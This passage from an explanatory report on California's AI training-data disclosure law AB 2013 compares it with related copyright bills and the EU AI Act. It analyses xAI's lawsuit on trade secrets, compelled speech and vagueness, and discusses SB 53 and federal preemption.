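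Lawsuits have revealed much more. Johnston points out that litigation exposed Anthropic's downloads of pirated books from collections including Books3 and LibGen, and that the company faces a $1.5 billion settlement over its training data. Its California summary doesn't name those collections and refers only to material that may be subject to third-party intellectual property rights. A court can order a company to hand over internal records, whereas AB 2013 lets the company describe its data in its own words. But authors need some reason to suspect a company before they can sue it, and a summary that named its datasets could give them one.

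*Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), which compares copyright rules for AI, finds the same weakness elsewhere: developers must disclose less than copyright owners would need to enforce their rights. None of the rules it examines would require developers to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output. Even a complete list of works would therefore not settle some disputes, such as how much to pay an illustrator for one picture among billions.

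### Could an illustrator find out about one drawing?

An illustrator who wants to know whether a company trained its image generator on a drawing from her website will probably not find out under AB 2013. Popular AI suggests that a developer's summary could give her a dataset and a collection period to check. If the summary named LAION-5B, she could look for her drawing there, and if the developer stopped collecting data before she posted the drawing, she could rule that developer out. OpenAI's summary gives her no dataset to search, and its collection period runs from about 2018 to the present.

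The EU summary might get her slightly further. Anthropic's summary lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and she could check whether the archive includes her site. But this would not tell her whether Anthropic kept that page after filtering the data or ever copied the drawing. When the form came out, *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025) described it as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". A European Parliament report has called for an itemized list of every protected work used in training, which would answer her question.

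Adam Schiff introduced the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act in the US House of Representatives in April 2024. It would have required developers to send the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted works in their training data. The notices would have gone into a public database. The illustrator could have searched it, but she would have found her drawing only if the summaries named individual works, and the bill did not define "sufficiently detailed." The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

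California's AB 412, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have helped her most. It would let copyright owners ask a developer directly about their work and require the developer to reply. An early version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), allowed owners to sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses. The Assembly passed the bill in 2025, but it stalled in the Senate and was left for the 2026 session.

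| Rule | Level of detail | Who receives it | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | General description of datasets | The public | None of its own; Unfair Competition Law | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Standard form with size ranges and types of source | The public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Schiff's bill | Summary of copyrighted works | Register of Copyrights, then the public | At least $5,000 | Expired January 2025 |
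| AB 412 | Answers about particular works | The copyright owner who asks | $1,000 per violation or actual losses, in the early version | Passed the Assembly in 2025; carried into 2026 |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that developers could not comply with AB 412. No complete database exists for checking who owns each of billions of files, and an image copied from the web often carries no record of its creator. EFF also warned that large companies could afford to try to comply, but start-ups and hobbyists could not. Supporters, including the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, replied that artists cannot protect their work without knowing who has used it. They could also point out that the bill required developers to document only the copyrighted works they knew they had used.

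EFF's objection is convincing against a full inventory of owners. It is weaker against a single request, because the illustrator supplies the drawing and the developer only has to look for a match in data it has kept. Limiting the inventory to known works makes it more practical, but also favors developers that avoid finding out what is in their data.

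## xAI's constitutional challenge and the federal threat to state AI laws

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI argues that California is taking its trade secrets without paying for them, forcing it to speak, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

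On 16 January 2026 xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop California from enforcing the law during the lawsuit. To get one, a company usually has to show that it is likely to win and that it would suffer serious harm in the meantime. District Judge Jesus Bernal denied the request in an order dated 4 March, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. California's Department of Justice said it "celebrates this key win", according to CGTN's *xAI loses bid to halt California AI data disclosure law* (2026).

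xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, and Bernal paused the case in his own court. The company told the appeals judges that his decision was "flawed from top to bottom", Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. At the argument on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, according to a Reuters report that Popular AI cites. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers must still comply with AB 2013. The appeal concerns only the injunction, and the lawsuit can continue whichever side wins it.

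### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. In the leading case, Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), Monsanto, a pesticide maker, objected to a federal agency disclosing the company's test data. The Supreme Court held that disclosure could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not otherwise. Whether disclosure is a taking therefore depends largely on how much secrecy a company could reasonably expect.

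xAI argues that AB 2013 is automatically a taking because it requires the company to reveal the sources, sizes and types of its datasets and how they further its models' purpose. It says it keeps all of this secret. Employees sign confidentiality agreements, and only those who need the datasets know where xAI stores them, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. xAI also argues that the law upsets the expectations on which it invested in its data.

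Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that AB 2013 covers models released before it passed, which could strengthen that argument. But this probably helps xAI only a little, because the company was founded in 2023 and most of the period in which it crawled the web for Grok 4.5 came after Governor Newsom signed the bill.

California argues that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bernal largely agreed. He accepted that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets, but faulted xAI for describing its own in a "generalized, abstract" way, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). He was ruling on the complaint as written, so a more specific one might do better. A company can add such detail without making its secrets public, because courts can let it file sensitive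 information under seal.

In its reply on appeal, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. That could be true of a developer with an unusual source, such as a manufacturer's archive of repair manuals. But if the law lets the developer write "technical documents licensed from third parties", its rivals would learn very little. xAI's own California summary is about that broad, and the state has not publicly objected to it. As Sokhansanj argues, xAI's claim is much weaker if the attorney general accepts summaries like OpenAI's.

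Earlier cases support both sides. In Philip Morris v. Reilly (2002), another federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose each brand's ingredients in order of quantity. xAI cited that decision in a Supreme Court brief on a related case. However, AB 2013 requires a summary of training data rather than the nearly complete recipe that Massachusetts required.

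In the related case, decided in 2025, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report how they set prices. It reasoned in part that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot expect as much secrecy. That reasoning fits AI companies less well, since they face far fewer rules than drug companies. Oregon also generally keeps trade secrets out of what it publishes, while AB 2013 has no such exception.

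### Compelled speech

The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent, about facts as well as opinions. Yet governments routinely make companies disclose facts, such as the saturated fat in food or the side effects of a drug. Courts allow this by applying less strict tests to some kinds of commercial speech.

| Test | When courts use it | What California would have to show | Who favors it here |
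|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most compelled speech | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it | xAI |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without regulating more speech than necessary | Judge Bernal applied it |
| Zauderer test | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, with no undue burden | California |

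The choice of test could decide the case. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, because a challenger can often find a way to serve the same interest that compels less speech. Most factual disclosure rules survive the Zauderer test, named after a 1985 case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs.

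xAI argues that this test applies only to correcting misleading advertisements. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review the Oregon decision, the company defined commercial speech as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". A training data summary does not offer to sell anyone anything.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) answered these arguments in a brief for itself and a coalition of 28 scholars and groups. It pointed out that the Supreme Court wrote only that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit held, in a case about cellphone disclosures in Berkeley, that Zauderer is not limited to preventing deception. Ninth Circuit panels normally have to follow the court's earlier decisions, so xAI's narrow reading of Zauderer has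 a better chance in the Supreme Court.

xAI's more promising precedent in the Ninth Circuit is X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), in which Musk's social media company challenged a California law on content moderation. That law required platforms to report how they handled certain controversial kinds of content. The court held that this would force them to reveal opinions on politically charged subjects.

xAI compares this with two of AB 2013's topics: how datasets further a system's purpose, and why the developer cleaned them. The coalition replies that there is nothing controversial about why developers clean data. This is usually true, since removing duplicates is hardly a political act. However, a developer that removed articles it considered politically slanted might have to reveal a contested judgment if the state demanded a specific explanation.

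xAI also accuses California of discriminating by viewpoint, because legislators wanted the disclosures partly to address bias in AI. The coalition answers that bias is often a technical fault. For example, a traffic model trained only on weekday commutes will predict weekend traffic badly. Sokhansanj adds that AB 2013 does not ask developers to report on bias at all.

Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says he accepted that "consumer curiosity" cannot justify the law, and that California had offered no other interest. xAI objects that he still ruled for the state because better evidence might emerge later.

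This may be xAI's best argument under intermediate scrutiny, because the government must justify restrictions on speech even at the injunction stage. In 1996 another appeals court blocked a Vermont law on labeling milk from cows treated with a growth hormone, holding that consumer curiosity alone was not a strong enough interest.

California has told the Ninth Circuit that it has "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The state argues that the information helps people compare systems and understand their limitations. Irwin had already made much the same argument when she proposed the bill. The coalition also cites public health, child safety and privacy.

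Judge Forrest's question is harder to answer. In its Supreme Court brief, xAI warned that the Oregon decision would let states make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs reveal how many hours its junior bankers work. Almost any fact about a company would leave consumers better informed, so that benefit alone doesn't limit what states can require. A more workable rule would let states require disclosure only of things that affect how well or safely a product works. That would cover a chatbot's training data, which influences its answers, but not a banker's hours, which do not change the terms of a loan.

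### Vagueness

Under the Fourteenth Amendment, a law is too vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it requires or if officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law, but less when a law affects speech. xAI argued in its injunction motion that AB 2013 is too vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Bernal did not think this claim was likely to succeed either, but xAI has raised it again on appeal.

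AB 2013 is unclear in places. Even legislative staff disagreed about what a company must disclose when it fine-tunes someone else's model. That question matters less for xAI, which builds its own models. Some of the law's duties are clear, such as giving the date when a developer first used its data. The attorney general could resolve much of the remaining doubt by publishing guidance or a sample summary.

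The vagueness claim is also in tension with the trade secret claim. xAI says it cannot tell how much detail the law demands, but that the required detail would destroy its secrets. A company may argue both in case one fails. Still, if the wording is loose enough to permit a few general sentences, xAI can probably comply without revealing anything valuable.

### How useful a general summary can be

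California has the opposite difficulty, because it defends AB 2013 as a modest law that asks only for general descriptions, and the more general a description is, the less consumers learn from it. The coalition writes that parents care whether a chatbot's training data includes datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material, and that financial advisers need to know whether a system was trained on confidential information. OpenAI's summary would help neither group, because it names no datasets.

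Other outside briefs also describe benefits that depend on detailed disclosure. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reported that the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and several AI researchers told the court that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination", which happens when a model trains on the questions that will later test it and so looks more capable than it is. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) also argued that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against misuse involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that outsiders cannot check this without transparency. But a developer could comply with AB 2013 by reporting that it filtered its data for safety, without saying what it removed.

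The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which defends free speech, also sided with California. According to its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute argued that courts should apply relaxed review to laws that promote accurate information about commercial products, and that xAI had not shown an undue burden on its speech. The institute considers the summaries valuable to citizens as well as shoppers, because AI companies control what the public knows about systems that shape public debate.

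The thin summaries would hurt California's case more under strict scrutiny than under Zauderer. Under Zauderer, a small benefit to consumers may be enough, since the burden is small too. The coalition notes that xAI called the burden "economically devastating" but has published a summary and is still in business. Under strict scrutiny, the state would struggle to show that summaries as general as OpenAI's serve a compelling interest.

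As a compromise, a developer could name widely available datasets such as Common Crawl and describe its private sources only by type. That would give researchers something to examine without revealing the full mix of data or where to find the rarest material.

### SB 53 and other disclosure laws

SB 53, another California law in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, to disclose safety information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their risk assessments. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days.

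| | AB 2013 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Any developer of generative AI for public use | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on the largest |
| Subject | Training data | Catastrophic risks and safety practices |
| Trade secrets | No exception | Developers may redact them |
| Penalty | None of its own | Up to $1 million per violation |

The right to redact makes SB 53 less vulnerable than AB 2013 to a trade secret claim, but SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a free speech claim. A developer can state the size of a dataset as a fact, but its plan for preventing a catastrophe involves opinions about which dangers are serious and how much risk is acceptable. Such a plan is closer to the reports that the Ninth Circuit rejected in X Corp. v. Bonta. But California has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in helping people choose a chatbot, so SB 53 might survive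 a stricter test that AB 2013 would fail.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI could also threaten New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also require disclosures from frontier developers. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies a stronger basis for suing. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten other laws less, because it would depend more on AB 2013's wording.

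The headline overstates the immediate effect, because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois. Judges there could still find the reasoning persuasive, and legislators might hesitate to pass laws that invite a lawsuit. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the groups in the coalition, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was "probably pretty low". He said the groups had mobilized because an xAI win would rule out so many other transparency laws.

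### Federal preemption

Federal law could also preempt, or override, AB 2013. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also used the order to ask the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

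The order does not preempt AB 2013 by itself, because a president cannot cancel a state law without authority from Congress. But it singles out laws that compel AI developers to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. xAI and California are arguing about whether AB 2013 does so, and a ruling for xAI would make the law an easy target. The November 2026 congressional elections did not change the order, which the president can keep or revoke on his own.

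In August 2026, the Justice Department filed in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI had also sued Colorado in April over that state's broad AI law (Simpson, 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). The company has therefore challenged AI rules in at least three states, including California.

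Congress could preempt AB 2013 directly. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

It is unclear whether that wording would cover AB 2013. xAI could argue that the law targets development, since training is how developers build a model. California could reply that AB 2013 lets developers train on whatever they like and requires a summary only when they offer the resulting model to the public. If the ban did apply, the draft's federal duties would partly replace SB 53, but those duties concern catastrophic risk and would not require developers to tell consumers what data a chatbot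 was trained on.

The draft has not become law. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 expire, so the draft's supporters would then have to start again in the new House, where Irwin will have a vote.
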